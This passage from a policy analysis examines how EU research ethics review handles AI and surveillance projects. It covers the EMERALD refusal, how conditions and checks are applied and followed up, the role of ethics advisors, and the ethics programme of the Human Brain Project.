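According to Chiusi, the reviewers listed as ethics problems the involvement of refugees and asylum seekers, privacy, and risks to people and the environment. They found that the applicants had not explained in enough detail how they would reduce these risks. They also saw potential for criminal or terrorist abuse.

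The agency rejected EMERALD because Horizon 2020 could fund only research with an exclusive focus on civil applications, and the proposal named closer civil-military cooperation and a more competitive European defence industry as major objectives. The applicants replied that "defence" had been an unfortunate choice of word, but the reviewers did not accept this. According to the rejection letter, the other ethics issues "were not part of the grounds for rejection".

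The refusal of EMERALD, the best-known refusal of an AI-related project, is thus weak evidence that ethics review stops dangerous AI. It shows that reviewers can identify a range of risks to people and will enforce a clear legal limit, but not that they would have refused the project for its effects on refugees. If the applicants had left out the defence objectives, the panel might well have cleared it with conditions.

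Chiusi found that EMERALD closely resembled several maritime surveillance projects that the EU did fund. A companion article, *Blurred Lines* (Chiusi, 2024), identified three funded projects whose documents named military users or customers: EURMARS, FLEXI-cross and ROBORDER. When AlgorithmWatch asked how these differed from EMERALD, the Commission replied only that reviewers had found an exclusively civil focus in the three projects but not in EMERALD.

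AlgorithmWatch concludes that the EU applies its ethics assessment inconsistently. But EMERALD may be a different case, because it made defence an objective, while the others listed military bodies as potential users of civil technology. The Commission's guidance allows research on dual-use technology if the intended application is civil. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Campaign* page, a Commission spokesperson similarly said that a "military audience" for ROBORDER's results did not by itself call the project's civil focus into question.

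This distinction is coherent, but it makes a lot depend on wording. EMERALD's reviewers also went further, arguing that a project cannot have an exclusively civil focus if a military body carries out its civilian tasks. By that reasoning, some of the funded projects should have failed too. It's hard to settle the matter from outside because Chiusi received only three of the proposal's 90 pages and partly redacted versions of 12 other documents.

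EMERALD might not count as an ethics refusal today, because the scientific evaluators now check the civil focus and could reject it before the ethics experts reached a decision. This change may partly explain why no border-security proposals had been refused on ethics grounds under Horizon Europe by the end of 2023.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A low refusal rate is compatible with both excellent and very poor review. If one in every 500 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals carried a grave risk, that would be about 29 of the 14,724. If the one refused proposal were among them, the other 28 would not have been refused.

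Reviewers might have spotted all 28 and imposed conditions that removed the danger, in which case they missed nothing. Or they might have dealt with three and overlooked 25, and so missed 86% of the grave risks. The published record would look the same in both cases, because reviewers imposed conditions on 8,275 proposals for many different reasons, and a difference of 25 would not be noticeable in that total.

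Counting only the proposals with conditions would not help much either. A panel might require an AI project to improve its consent form but not notice that others could use the project's model to track dissidents. The proposal would still be recorded as a conditional clearance.

Deterrence further complicates the calculation, because if the review deters many people from submitting risky proposals, fewer of the proposals that reviewers see will carry grave risks.

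To estimate how much reviewers miss, the Commission could give a random sample of cleared proposals to a second panel that doesn't know the first result. If one proposal in 500 carried a grave risk, a sample of 500 would contain one on average, but about 37% of such samples would contain none. The study would therefore need several thousand proposals, or it could concentrate on fields such as surveillance, where grave risks are presumably more common. It would still miss any risk that both panels overlooked.

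### Conditions, or a different topic

Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, has raised the more basic objection that the funding topic itself can be the problem. Ethics experts see a proposal only after the Commission has published a call. If the call is for automated surveillance of a sea border, every suitable proposal will offer that. The experts can demand better safeguards, but by then the EU has already decided to pay for such a system.

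In principle, the experts could still object, because a project that might violate fundamental rights meets the criteria for an ethics assessment. But few panels are likely to refuse a project for its basic purpose, because that would imply that the Commission's own call was unethical and that the competing proposals would have to be refused too.

AlgorithmWatch complains that border agencies and the security industry have too much influence over what the EU chooses to research. Its brief recommends giving migrants, civil society groups and independent academics a formal role in EU-funded research. That would bring in criticism earlier than ethics review does, though those groups could still be overruled.

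Defenders of the present system can answer that review works through conditions and deterrence, so counting refusals is the wrong way to judge it. De Waele and colleagues offer some support for this view: they found that reviewers asked for a later ethics check in only 3.1% of the screened proposals, and they suggest that early review, together with contact between project officers and applicants, may reduce the need for later checks.

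Reviewers recommended these checks before the projects began, so that figure measures how often they expected problems rather than how often problems occurred. De Waele and colleagues also had no data on how many of the checks took place or on their results.

The high share of conditional clearances better supports the defence of ethics review, since most proposals under Horizon 2020 left the review with new obligations. But in Horizon Europe only an assessment panel can write requirements, so the defence now depends much more on the right proposals reaching that panel.

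Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different risks. Conditions on a project can address a biased dataset or a missing safeguard, but they do little when the harm comes from the system working as its designers intended, as critics fear with border surveillance. The remedy then is to refuse the project or not to publish the call. There seems to be no public example of EU reviewers refusing an AI project because of its purpose.

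### The 2028–2034 programme

The next framework programme may weaken the legal basis for ethics screening and assessment. The ethics article in the European Commission's July 2025 proposal keeps most of the applicants' duties but drops the Commission's own duties to screen proposals and reject unacceptable ones. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the member states' negotiating text of June 2026, leaves that article largely as the Commission wrote it.

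| | Current regulation | Commission proposal, 2025 | Council text, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics self-assessment | A general duty of participants | Only in award procedures that the work programme identifies | Same as the proposal |
| Duty to screen proposals for ethics issues | Yes | Not in the ethics article | Not in the ethics article |
| Duty to reject or end ethically unacceptable projects | Yes | Not in the ethics article | Not in the ethics article; the funder may reject or end projects that break security rules |
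| Military and dual-use research | Exclusively civil focus, until a recent amendment | Defence-focused innovation funding possible | Dedicated dual-use calls, and dual-use work possible in open calls |

Under both drafts, the work programme, in which the Commission sets out its calls, would determine which applicants have to assess their own ethics issues. The Commission could still require this self-assessment for every call that involves research, and it could keep screening proposals as it does now. Both drafts allow extra time for projects that undergo an ethics assessment, so their drafters evidently expect assessments to continue. But a future Commission that wanted faster grants could cut back the review without changing the law. There is pressure for speed, since both drafts shorten the time for signing a grant from eight months to seven.

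The Council is firmer on security. It added an article under which the Commission is to carry out reviews and checks where appropriate, and projects that break the security rules "may be rejected or terminated at any time". Its definition of research security covers the use of technology to suppress or undermine fundamental rights. Some of what ethics experts now examine could therefore move to the security procedure, where the sanction would be clearer.

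Neither version of the ethics article mentions AI. The Council's introductory text calls for the responsible, ethical and human-centred use of AI, but that passage is mainly about how researchers use it and how that affects the quality of proposals. The list of activities the programme may not fund still includes no kind of AI.

The civil-only rule is weakening faster. In July 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, confirmed that the next programme would support dual-use projects throughout, according to Science|Business' *Parliament divided over dual use next EU research programme*. The Commission had earlier suggested exempting only the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups and high-risk technology. Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the change, and some raised their concerns with Zaharieva that October, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express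 concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*.

Parliament has nevertheless backed a similar change to the current programme, Horizon Europe. It voted 519 to 119 for an amendment that opens the programme to civil projects with potential military uses, according to CE Report's *European Parliament backs stronger EU defence industry support*.

The rules for 2028–2034 also need Parliament's agreement. ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026) reported in March that Parliament expected to vote in September or October 2026 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The June text is therefore a negotiating position, and it leaves out contested points such as the budget.

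If the dual-use provisions survive, a consortium like EMERALD's could apply to a dual-use call and state its defence objectives openly. Reviewers could no longer refuse it for those objectives. They would have to decide whether the risks to refugees, privacy and public safety justified refusing it, which EMERALD's reviewers never had to do.

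## After the grant is signed: requirements, checks and audits

Under Horizon 2020, experts allowed most of the proposals they had doubts about to go ahead, subject to conditions. The value of the review therefore depends largely on how projects handled those conditions and whether anyone checked the work again. Later checks are especially important for AI because many faults appear only in training or trials.

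### What a project has to hand in

According to the European Commission's manual for Horizon 2020, an ethics requirement could oblige a project to supply information, report regularly, appoint an advisor, undergo an ethics check or adjust its methods. Only adjusting the methods necessarily changes the research.

If a requirement is due before signature, the applicants normally update the ethics section of their project description. If it is due later, it becomes an "ethics deliverable", a document that the project must submit by a given month. *Horizon Europe Research Ethics* (Karatzas, 2022), by the Commission's head of research ethics at the time, gives information on consent procedures and copies of ethics approvals as examples.

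Requirements often start from a gap in the proposal. When the gap is a missing explanation, the obvious remedy is to ask for another document. In the European Commission's *Ethics Summary Report* on a maritime surveillance proposal from a 2019 call, the experts complained that the applicants had not clearly explained how they would handle ethics issues concerning human participants, including volunteers in coast guard training and workshops.

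Winners of European Research Council (ERC) grants write a note that answers each requirement separately, with approvals and other documents attached as numbered annexes, according to the ERC's *How to reply to an ethics report* (2023). Each project can consult its ethics officer at the ERC's agency. For other EU grants, the project officer who manages the grant judges whether the documents are satisfactory and can call in ethics experts.

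Suppose a panel requires the team with the emergency-ranking model to test it on patients over 80 by month 12. The team would submit a test report, and the officer could check whether it looked complete and covered the right age group. But the officer might not realise that all the test patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data, where the model would do best. Official descriptions of the procedure mention documents, discussions and site visits, but no independent tests of a system.

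Most Horizon Europe projects no longer submit their approvals, certificates and consent forms. They keep them on file in case the funder asks, according to the ERC's *Ethics guidance*. The Czech agency for international education, DZS (2021), explained that the rule was meant to reduce bureaucracy and relies on trust, because a project may never be checked. Checks may be random or follow a recommendation.

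### What can trigger a second look

The funder chooses between an ethics check and the more thorough mid-project ethics review based on the grant's size and how serious or complex the issues are.

Either examination can start on the recommendation of the experts who read the proposal. The project officer can also start one during the work, for instance after receiving unsatisfactory documents, hearing of a problem from the ethics advisor, or learning of unplanned activities. Ordinary technical reviews can cover ethics too, according to a presentation that DZS posted in April 2021.

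According to the University of Ljubljana guide, checks and mid-project ethics reviews both rely on information from the project itself, although reviewers may visit the site. An ethics audit follows a substantial breach and can take place even after the grant has ended, according to BBMRI-ERIC, a European research infrastructure for biobanks.

The funder can reject a deliverable, add requirements, or suspend payments or the whole project, according to the European Commission's *Introduction to the Ethics Appraisal Process*. If it finds that a project has broken the rules, it can amend the grant agreement and, in severe cases, reduce or terminate the grant.

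Requirements that experts set after a check, review or audit are binding under the grant agreement. This partly makes up for the limits on screening in Horizon Europe, because experts can again demand specific changes once the project is running, when there may be a trained model to examine. For AI, this is potentially the most useful power in the procedure, but someone has to start a check, review or audit before experts can use it.

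Projects must also tell the funder about substantial new ethics issues. The ERC gives the example of a device that, after three years of research, is unexpectedly ready for testing on humans, which nobody had foreseen in the proposal. An AI team may find it harder to recognise when to report. A speech model may gradually get better at revealing who is ill, with no distinct event, such as a first test on a human, to prompt the team to write to the funder.

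### How much the experts asked for

In their sample of conditionally cleared Horizon 2020 proposals, Buljan and colleagues counted 31,720 ethics requirements:

| | Individual fellowships | Doctoral networks | European Research Council grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditionally cleared proposals | 3,054 | 417 | 1,465 |
| Ethics requirements | 14,249 | 3,625 | 13,846 |
| Median per proposal | 3 | 6 | 8 |
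| Due after signature | 99.4% | 99.5% | 26.0% |
| Median month due | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Proposals marked for an ethics check | 141 (5%) | 43 (10%) | 185 (13%) |

The European Research Council had more leverage, at least in principle, because it could delay signing until applicants had met most of the requirements. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes (the fellowships and networks), nearly all the documents were due after the funder had committed itself. Buljan and colleagues had no evidence on whether one approach was more effective.

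The deadlines suit some risks better than others. A consent form is useful in month 3 because the team needs it before the first interview, but a report on a model's errors is much less useful then because the team may not have trained one yet.

Experts were more likely to ask for a check if a proposal had many requirements or came from the social sciences and humanities. They were also more likely to ask for one if it had several requirements under less common headings, such as misuse and dual use, and less likely if it had several on animals or on environment and safety. The experts seem to have saved checks for problems without a standard procedure. AI had no heading of its own at the time, but the problems it raised would often have lacked a standard procedure too.

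In the larger study by De Waele and colleagues, experts marked 458 of the screened proposals (3.1%) for a check. De Waele and colleagues knew of no ethics audit in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes during Horizon 2020. Neither they nor Buljan and colleagues report results from the recommended checks.

The change of programme also makes the term "ethics check" confusing. According to the European Commission, Horizon 2020 used it for what is now the mid-project ethics review by a panel. The 458 recommendations are therefore for this more thorough examination, and they leave out anything project officers looked into on their own initiative.

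### Settled early, or never examined

De Waele and colleagues attribute the low number of checks to the funder having already settled the problems. That is plausible for a missing permit or a poor consent form, but it can't be true of problems that arise later, such as a bias that shows up only when a model is used on real patients.

Their yearly figures also suggest that the number of checks did not follow the need for them. Among proposals that scored well enough for immediate funding, experts marked 67 of 1,577 (4.2%) for a check in 2017 but only 16 of 1,895 (0.8%) in 2020. Over the same period, the number of ethics issues they flagged rose from about 3,000 to about 5,000.

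Those trends don't necessarily conflict, since much of the increase came from data protection and from environment and safety, where a project may need paperwork rather than a visit from a panel. But if proposals had become better prepared, experts would presumably have flagged fewer issues. It seems at least as likely that experts or the agency changed their view of what checks were for.

A clear example of such a change comes from COFUND, the part of the scheme that helps regional and national bodies pay for fellowships. In 2014, experts marked 21 of 23 COFUND proposals for a check. De Waele and colleagues write that this created unnecessary work, and the records show no COFUND proposals marked in the next six years. The agency monitors these grants through compulsory ethics deliverables instead. That was probably sensible, because the applicants don't yet know which research topics they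 will fund. But the number of checks fell to zero for administrative reasons, so the fall doesn't indicate how risky the research was.

Projects had to submit thousands of documents, and officers could reject them or ask questions without organising a formal check. A project might have improved its plans after a phone call that no database recorded, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that nobody examined the projects.

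Even so, reading a project's documents is different from examining its work. The absence of known audits is also weak evidence that there were no problems, because an audit happens only if the Commission learns of a substantial breach, and most of what it knows about a project comes from the project itself.

Since the change in Horizon Europe, early settlement is a weaker explanation for any low number of checks. One of the main reasons a project officer starts a check is an unsatisfactory document, and an officer who receives no document can't start one for that reason. Starting a check then depends more on the original experts' recommendations, on ethics advisors and on researchers who report their own problems.

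### Whether the documents bear on AI risk

Much of the paperwork concerns personal data. Of all the issues that experts flagged in De Waele and colleagues' study, a quarter were about data protection and 0.7% were about misuse. Review panels took on more data protection lawyers and officers after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018.

Data protection is relevant to AI because a team that trains a model on hospital records could expose patients' data before the model makes any decisions. But the team could also store every record lawfully and still produce a model that gives the wrong patients low priority for care. Lawyers are well placed to notice the privacy problem but may not be looking for errors in how the model ranks patients.

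The ethics review carried out during MARISA, a Horizon 2020 project with about €8 million in EU funding, is partly public. Between May 2017 and February 2020, the project's consortium built software that combined radar, satellite and ship-tracking data with material from the internet to detect suspicious vessels. Its members included defence ministries, arms manufacturers and a NATO research organisation.

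The consortium used Twitter data in its second round of trials, according to AlgorithmWatch's *MARISA*, a case study that quotes the project's own reports. It had anonymised the message IDs, but the messages could still contain personal data, which worried the project's data protection team. An EU ethics review report in March 2019, month 23 of the 34-month project, also identified the use of social media data as a challenge.

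The consortium then relied on a data protection impact assessment and on a literature analysis by a researcher at Laurea, a Finnish university and consortium member. It concluded that using Twitter data in the trials posed no risk to the rights of the people concerned, though use after the project remained a challenge. The EU reviewers noticed a risk, but the project's own staff had noticed it too. The published account describes an analysis of the risk but no change to the trials.

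The trials also included detecting irregular immigration, which could affect people far more than a stray name in a tweet. MARISA examined such effects in a separate assessment of its impact on society and wrote a code of conduct, but the EU procedure gave it little help with this. *An Ethical Framework for Maritime Surveillance Technology Projects* (Sarlio-Siintola, Tammilehto and Siintola, 2019) discusses MARISA alongside RANGER, a long-range radar project. It found that Horizon 2020's ethics guidelines concentrated on traditional research integrity and offered limited guidance on live trials or the finished product.

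RANGER's radar is a good test of that criticism because it does not directly capture information about individuals. The project's ethics report, *Societally Acceptable and Ethically Sustainable Way of Performing Maritime Surveillance*, still dealt with privacy, since someone could combine radar data with other sources to identify people. Sarlio-Siintola and colleagues also point out that authorities that can see further out to sea will see more people in distress and have a legal and moral duty to help them, an issue that a privacy assessment would not normally cover.

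Their remedy is to identify a technology's ethical, legal and social effects early and turn them into concrete design specifications. Two of the three authors also wrote RANGER's ethics report, so they knew the work well but were partly promoting their own method. Still, people who do ethics work for EU projects have little reason to exaggerate how narrow it is.

AlgorithmWatch, which is outside the review process, reached a similar conclusion after examining more than 20 EU-funded projects on borders and migration, including work on emotion recognition and automated risk assessment. Many appeared to comply with ethics requirements only superficially, by following basic data protection law and research integrity rules, and they rarely addressed fairness and bias. Projects that published an analysis of ethical risks described their countermeasures briefly and vaguely.

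This evidence is more useful for judging what projects publish than what they do. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation, selected the projects and could not obtain many of the documents it requested, some of which may contain better ethics work. It also cites the MARISA and RANGER study in support, so the two sources are not entirely independent. Still, bias is one of the first things an ethics reviewer should ask about in a system that assesses travellers, and it is worrying if even the public documents seldom discuss it.

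AlgorithmWatch also documented that surveillance outputs from ANDROMEDA, a later maritime project, were in use in Greece, and that components from two other projects had become part of working border security tools. Ethics checks and mid-project reviews apply only while a project is running. Once a project's results are in use, the EU procedure offers little beyond a possible audit, even though the people at risk by then are travellers and refugees instead of volunteers.

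Horizon 2020 also had a policy, separate from the ethics appraisal, called "responsible research and innovation". It asked researchers to consider ethics, public engagement, gender equality and several other aims. *Needed* (Novitzky, 2020) summarises a study of how this worked in practice, in which a team used language-processing software to analyse the stated objectives of 13,644 projects and interviewed 257 grantees. The team found that societal values featured in the EU's strategies but were nearly absent from the projects' objectives. Many researchers did not understand the policy well, and some used its name as an empty label.

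The finding suggests that ethical aims seldom influenced what projects set out to build. It does not show that ethics requirements were ineffective, because a project would describe a consent procedure or a bias test in its work plan, not in its objectives. Novitzky recommends making societal values and ethics a mandatory condition of funding. But the ethics appraisal was already mandatory, and the border projects suggest that an obligation can produce documents without much effect on the technology.

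Neither Buljan and colleagues nor De Waele and colleagues recorded how many projects changed their methods because of an ethics requirement, or how many the funder suspended or cut on ethics grounds. Those numbers would be more informative than the evidence above. The ERC says that, for the minority of grants with serious or complex issues, it may require changes to a project's scope, objectives or methods "in exceptional cases". If such changes are also rare in practice, ethics requirements mostly add safeguards and paperwork to research that otherwise goes ahead as planned.

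## Ethics advisors and ethics teams inside projects

An ethics check takes place only if someone sees a reason to start one. An ethicist who follows the work is well placed to see that reason, and might even resolve the problem before a check is needed. EU-funded projects can involve ethicists in two ways. They can appoint an independent advisor, or a board of at least three, to comment from outside, or they can include ethicists in the consortium as paid members who work beside the scientists and engineers.

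### What an advisor can do

A project chooses its own ethics advisor and pays that person from its own budget, even when the EU's reviewers have required the appointment. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023), which a group of ethics experts first drafted in 2012.

The Commission vets its own reviewers. Under Horizon 2020, it selected them from a database after examining their CVs and trained them before their first review, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The guidance leaves projects to check advisors' CVs and expertise themselves, and suggests they ask their own ethics officers, law faculties or philosophy departments for names. The Commission acknowledges that qualified people are harder to find for AI than for medicine or animal research, so a project may have an advisor who knows data protection law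 well but can't judge whether a model's test results are convincing.

Ethics advisors must be independent of the project. In slides presented in October 2023, the European Commission ruled out anyone who helped prepare the proposal, collaborates substantially with the research group, holds a position of authority at a participating organisation or "stands to benefit should the project be positively evaluated". Read literally, the last condition would exclude every advisor whose fee appears in the proposal. The officials presumably had larger interests in mind, but it is hard to make anyone fully independent of the organisation that hires them. As a safeguard, the Commission says the fee must not depend on any particular ethics outcome, though an advisor who hopes for more such work may still hesitate to write a harsh report.

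The Commission also allows some looser roles:

| Role | Independent of the project? | Reports to the funder? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor or board that the reviewers required | Yes | Yes, on a schedule that the reviewers set |
| Advisor or board that the applicants proposed | Strongly recommended | Not necessarily, though the Commission recommends written reports |
| Ethics mentor | No, can be a colleague from the same department | No, but the Commission recommends keeping a report on file |
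| Ethics partner in the consortium | No | Only as part of the consortium |

Applicants who propose an independent advisor may avoid having to appoint another later. That gives them a reason to think about ethics early. It also lets them choose the advisor before any reviewer has described what expertise the project needs.

Where relevant, advisors should be able to attend project meetings, read technical reports and draft papers, and check that the project has its approvals. Advisors on classified projects may need security clearance. For the emergency-ranking model, an advisor could read the report on error rates and ask for separate results for patients over 80. But the Commission's list covers meetings and documents and does not mention access to a system for testing. If the team had not measured errors by age, the advisor would have to persuade it to do so.

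When reviewers require an advisor, they also decide which topics the advisor must cover and when reports are due. They may ask for a first report in month 3 or 6 if something must be settled early, for example before the project recruits volunteers. Otherwise, one report a year may be enough. But a model can change a lot in a year, so an annual report may describe a system the team has already replaced.

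The advisor's strongest power is to recommend that the funder start an ethics check or a mid-project ethics review. The Commission does not restrict this power, and a confidentiality agreement may not stop an advisor from reporting ethical misconduct to the funder. Advisors' recommendations could partly make up for the small number of checks that reviewers recommend in advance, since an advisor may learn things that nobody could have known from the proposal.

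Advisors have much less freedom to speak publicly. They may not reveal anything about a project's activities or results without written approval from the project or the funder. An advisor who thinks the emergency-ranking model is dangerous could write to the Commission, but would need that approval to warn a patients' group.

Advisors also can't normally stop the work. The guidance refers in one place to "mandatory or regulatory powers" and in another to contractual powers, but it doesn't define either. Unless the project's own agreement with the advisor is more specific, the consortium can continue without following the advice. It remains solely responsible for complying with the ethics rules.

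The Commission wants advisors to be "facilitative" and not to obstruct the work unnecessarily, but to have "the courage to be strict" when there is a serious problem. The expert group that drafted the guidance warned that an advisor must not become "a symbolic cipher" with no effective power over the research or its methods.

An ethics adviser's role can be modest. Emanuela Ceva, the independent ethics adviser to the EU-funded project PROTECT, described the role as "one of consultancy" in an interview for the project's *How can large international research projects benefit from an outsider's gaze*. PROTECT's researchers interviewed vulnerable people. Ceva said they already knew the standard precautions, and that some might bring her doubts that needed discussion. This suits experienced fieldworkers who know when they are unsure, but it is less useful for an engineer who has no doubts about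 a model because nobody has checked how it treats a particular group.

### How often reviewers ask for one

Horizon 2020 reviewers seldom required an ethics advisor. Buljan and colleagues report in the main text of their study that 5.3% of conditionally cleared proposals had to appoint an advisor and 0.9% a board, but their abstract gives 9% and 1%. The lower figures are almost certainly right, because the percentages for the separate funding schemes correspond to a total of about 260 advisors and 47 boards among the 4,936 proposals.

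Reviewers required an ethics advisor for 14.9% of the conditionally cleared European Research Council proposals, but for only 1.2% of those in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes. Buljan and colleagues don't know why. The council looks for breakthroughs, so riskier research may explain some of the gap. Differences in how the two programmes organise their reviews may also contribute.

About 3.6% of all proposals in line for funding, including those that reviewers cleared without conditions, had to appoint an ethics advisor or board. This figure excludes the Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals that went to a full ethics assessment, where advisors were probably more common. It also excludes large technology consortia, which neither programme normally funds.

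Reviewers could require an advisor because the issues were complex or because the applicants seemed unable to manage them. About half of the proposals that needed an advisor or board also needed an ethics check, so in those cases the reviewers evidently did not think advice alone was enough. Buljan and colleagues add that such proposals had very rarely included any ethics monitoring.

Advisors matter more in Horizon Europe because reviewers at the screening stage can no longer write specific requirements, but advisors may not be much more common. The Commission's October 2023 slides show that reviewers cleared 89.7% of signed Horizon Europe projects without conditions and 10.2% with conditions. Appointing an advisor is one of those conditions, so probably no more than one project in ten was required to have one.

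The same figures show that the reform greatly reduced how often reviewers set conditions. Buljan and colleagues found that 58% of proposals received conditions in the Horizon 2020 schemes they studied. About nine in ten Horizon Europe projects now start with no requirements beyond the general duties and whatever the applicants themselves promised. The two samples cover different kinds of project, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling alone.

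### When advice becomes approval

The most direct criticism of ethics work in EU projects comes from people who have done it. In *Putting critique to work*, Leese, Lidén and Nikolova (2019) draw on their experience as ethics experts in EU security research projects. These projects typically bring together technical researchers, security companies and future users such as police forces and border guards. They may develop automated surveillance or predictive policing, and the partners often hope to sell the result.

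An ethicist in such a project faces political ambitions, commercial interests, the engineers' ideas of what counts as a solution, and the demands of the security services. Leese and colleagues argue that these pressures can turn ethics from a critical corrective into "a legitimizing function of mere 'ethics approval'". In a blog post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they add that experts can legitimise a project simply by taking part, even if they have no real influence on it.

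This could happen even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a consortium is building software to predict where burglaries will occur, and its ethicist recommends testing whether the software sends more patrols to poor districts. The team agrees but runs out of time to do the test. The consortium can still truthfully state on its website that an ethicist advised the project, and a police force considering the software may find the project less doubtful than if it had no ethicist.

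Leese and colleagues describe the choice of whether to join a project as a "dirty hands" dilemma. An ethicist who joins may reduce the harm but becomes partly responsible for it, while one who stays away keeps a clear conscience but leaves the decisions to others. The ethicist is often the first person a project turns to with questions about values, including what should count as a threat, and so has an opportunity to change how engineers and police officers think. Leese and colleagues therefore propose conditions that projects should meet so that ethicists can criticise them effectively, rather than concluding that ethicists should stay away.

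Their account is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is. All three work in critical security studies, a field sceptical of this kind of technology, and they rely on their own experience and don't count how often projects took or ignored advice. Outsiders could hardly make such a count, though, because the advice is usually confidential.

An advisor may also fear losing the position. In 2020 the Guardian, which had interviewed seven ethics experts, reported that the philosopher Peter Burgess had been removed from advisory boards after giving a television interview. The Commission denied that experts are removed. Both accounts may be true, because consortia appoint their own advisors and could drop one without a Commission decision. The Commission's guidance sets out no procedure for dismissing an advisor and no right of appeal. A well-known case could make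 other advisors more careful about what they say in public, whatever the reason for the removal.

Gemma Galdon Clavell objects that reviewers see a project only after the EU has chosen its topic, but she still called the ethics review "a robust mechanism" for judging whether a technology may raise ethical issues, in about:intel's *The EU's R&D process* (2021). Her objection about timing applies even more strongly to advisors, who start work after the EU has also chosen the consortium and approved its plan.

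### The Human Brain Project

The Commission recognises in its guidance that an independent advisor is sometimes the wrong choice. An advisor who helped design privacy into a system, for instance, would become part of the team and stop being independent. In such cases the Commission suggests making ethicists project partners, and adding an independent advisor or board if the research is highly sensitive.

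The Human Brain Project did both, on a larger scale than almost any other EU project could. It was one of only three EU research "flagships". It ran from 2013 to 2023 with more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million, according to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. Its researchers built brain atlases and simulations and worked on neuromorphic computing (computers modelled on the brain).

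The Human Brain Project spent 3% to 5% of its budget on ethical and social questions, according to EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that grew out of it. That is at least €12 million to €20 million over ten years, counting only the core budget. By comparison, the Commission warns projects in its guidance that a complicated case may take an advisor several full working days.

Ethics and society was one of 12 subprojects. Of the others, four were in neuroscience, six were in computing and one was for management. *Beyond Research Ethics*, an article by members of the ethics subproject, describes its four areas of work: looking ahead to possible consequences, philosophical reflection, public engagement, and helping researchers with ethics issues. The topics ranged from animal experiments to the possibility of conscious machines, according to *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, which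 also came out of this programme.

A separate ethics subproject gives ethicists time and colleagues, but it can also make other researchers feel less responsible for ethics. Aicardi, Reinsborough and Rose point out in *The integrated ethics and society programme of the Human Brain Project* that everyone who directed the research was responsible for anticipating society's needs. A neuroscientist with a deadline could easily have assumed that another subproject was handling this.

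The project's ethics rapporteurs, who linked each scientific work package to the ethics programme, were partly an answer to this problem. According to the Human Brain Project's *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP*, the team in each work package first looked for issues internally. The rapporteurs then met one another, received training in recognising ethics and dual-use problems, and met individually with members of the project's external ethics advisory board. After further three-way meetings, each team wrote a one-page list of its work package's ethical issues and updated it every year.

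A team that controls robots with simulated brain circuits might, for example, list military use of its software as an issue. A year later it would have to review the entry and report what it had done. This is more demanding than the EU's one-off self-assessment, and it involves people who know the software. But a single page can become a yearly formality if the team just resubmits the previous year's text.

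The ethicists also had some access to the project's leaders. According to slides in the Human Brain Project's *RRI in SGA3* (2021), an ethics director took part in governance during the project's last phase, and the head of the responsible-innovation work sat on the Science and Infrastructure Board. The slides also list an ombudsperson, a data governance group and a dual-use group. These ethicists could hear about a plan while the board was still discussing it, whereas an ordinary ethics advisor may have to rely on invitations to meetings.

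### What the ethics work changed

The Human Brain Project's ethicists noticed risks that the standard EU procedure would probably have missed. The EU's ethics form had no question about how a secret service might use a brain model. In 2018 the ethicists published an opinion on "responsible dual use" that covered political, security and intelligence uses of brain research as well as military ones. The Danish Board of Technology's *Human Brain Project* page lists reports from citizen workshops and an online consultation on the same subject.

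The Human Brain Project's ethicists also had time to consider risks from advanced AI. *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* discusses how a single research project could manage the possible existential risk from general AI and the nearer dangers of specialised systems. It started from the premise that the project itself might contribute significantly to AI, which was reasonable to consider for a project with six computing subprojects. The most capable systems of the following years were large language models from companies, and they owed little to brain simulation.

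It is much harder to find a scientific decision that changed as a result. The clearest effects are on how the project governed itself: the rapporteurs, the dual-use group, the data governance group and the yearly lists. The Commission's guidance also recommends the project's opinion and action plan on data protection as an example for other projects. A data governance group can affect research, for instance by refusing to let a team share patients' brain scans, but its existence doesn't show that it ever did so, or that the project's lawyers would otherwise have allowed the sharing.

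A clear example of an ethicist's influence would be a case where the project withheld a dataset, released software under a stricter licence, or redesigned an experiment, with a record of the ethicist's advice. Such decisions may well have occurred, but they are easy to miss because researchers often change a plan in conversation and later remember the change as their own idea. Most of the people who describe the ethics programme also ran it, and they have had more reason to explain their methods than to document cases where nobody listened. The Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), an anthology looking back on the programme, includes some contributions from outside the project.

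Scientific critics prompted the flagship project's best-documented change of course. According to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*, the project reformed its leadership and clarified its scientific direction after public criticism by the neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent and a wide debate. It shifted its emphasis from simulating the brain from the bottom up to building computing infrastructure for neuroscience. The dispute was mainly about scientific aims and management, not misuse or privacy.

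The project's foresight work also ended before the project did. *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020* (Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes a group at King's College London that was tasked with anticipating the social and ethical implications of the project's research. The group was part of the ethics division for seven of the project's ten years. The slides on the last phase list five tasks for the ethics work package, including neuroethics, coordination and gender equality, but none has foresight in its title, though other tasks may have covered some of it. Predictions about how a project's technology will be used should be easiest to make in its later years, when the technology is closest to use.

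Some of the ethics work continued after the grant, which is unusual because most EU consortia dissolve when their funding ends, and their advisors leave too. As the project was ending, EBRAINS published a vision for its own ethical and social responsibilities.

### Ethicists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, an American scholar of science policy, developed a more direct way to study whether an outsider can influence research. In his "socio-technical integration research", a social scientist or philosopher spends about twelve weeks in a laboratory and regularly talks with researchers about decisions they are currently making. They discuss what prompted each decision, what considerations bear on it, the alternatives and the possible consequences. The visitor records each conversation, and so can see whether a researcher starts to consider new things and then acts differently.

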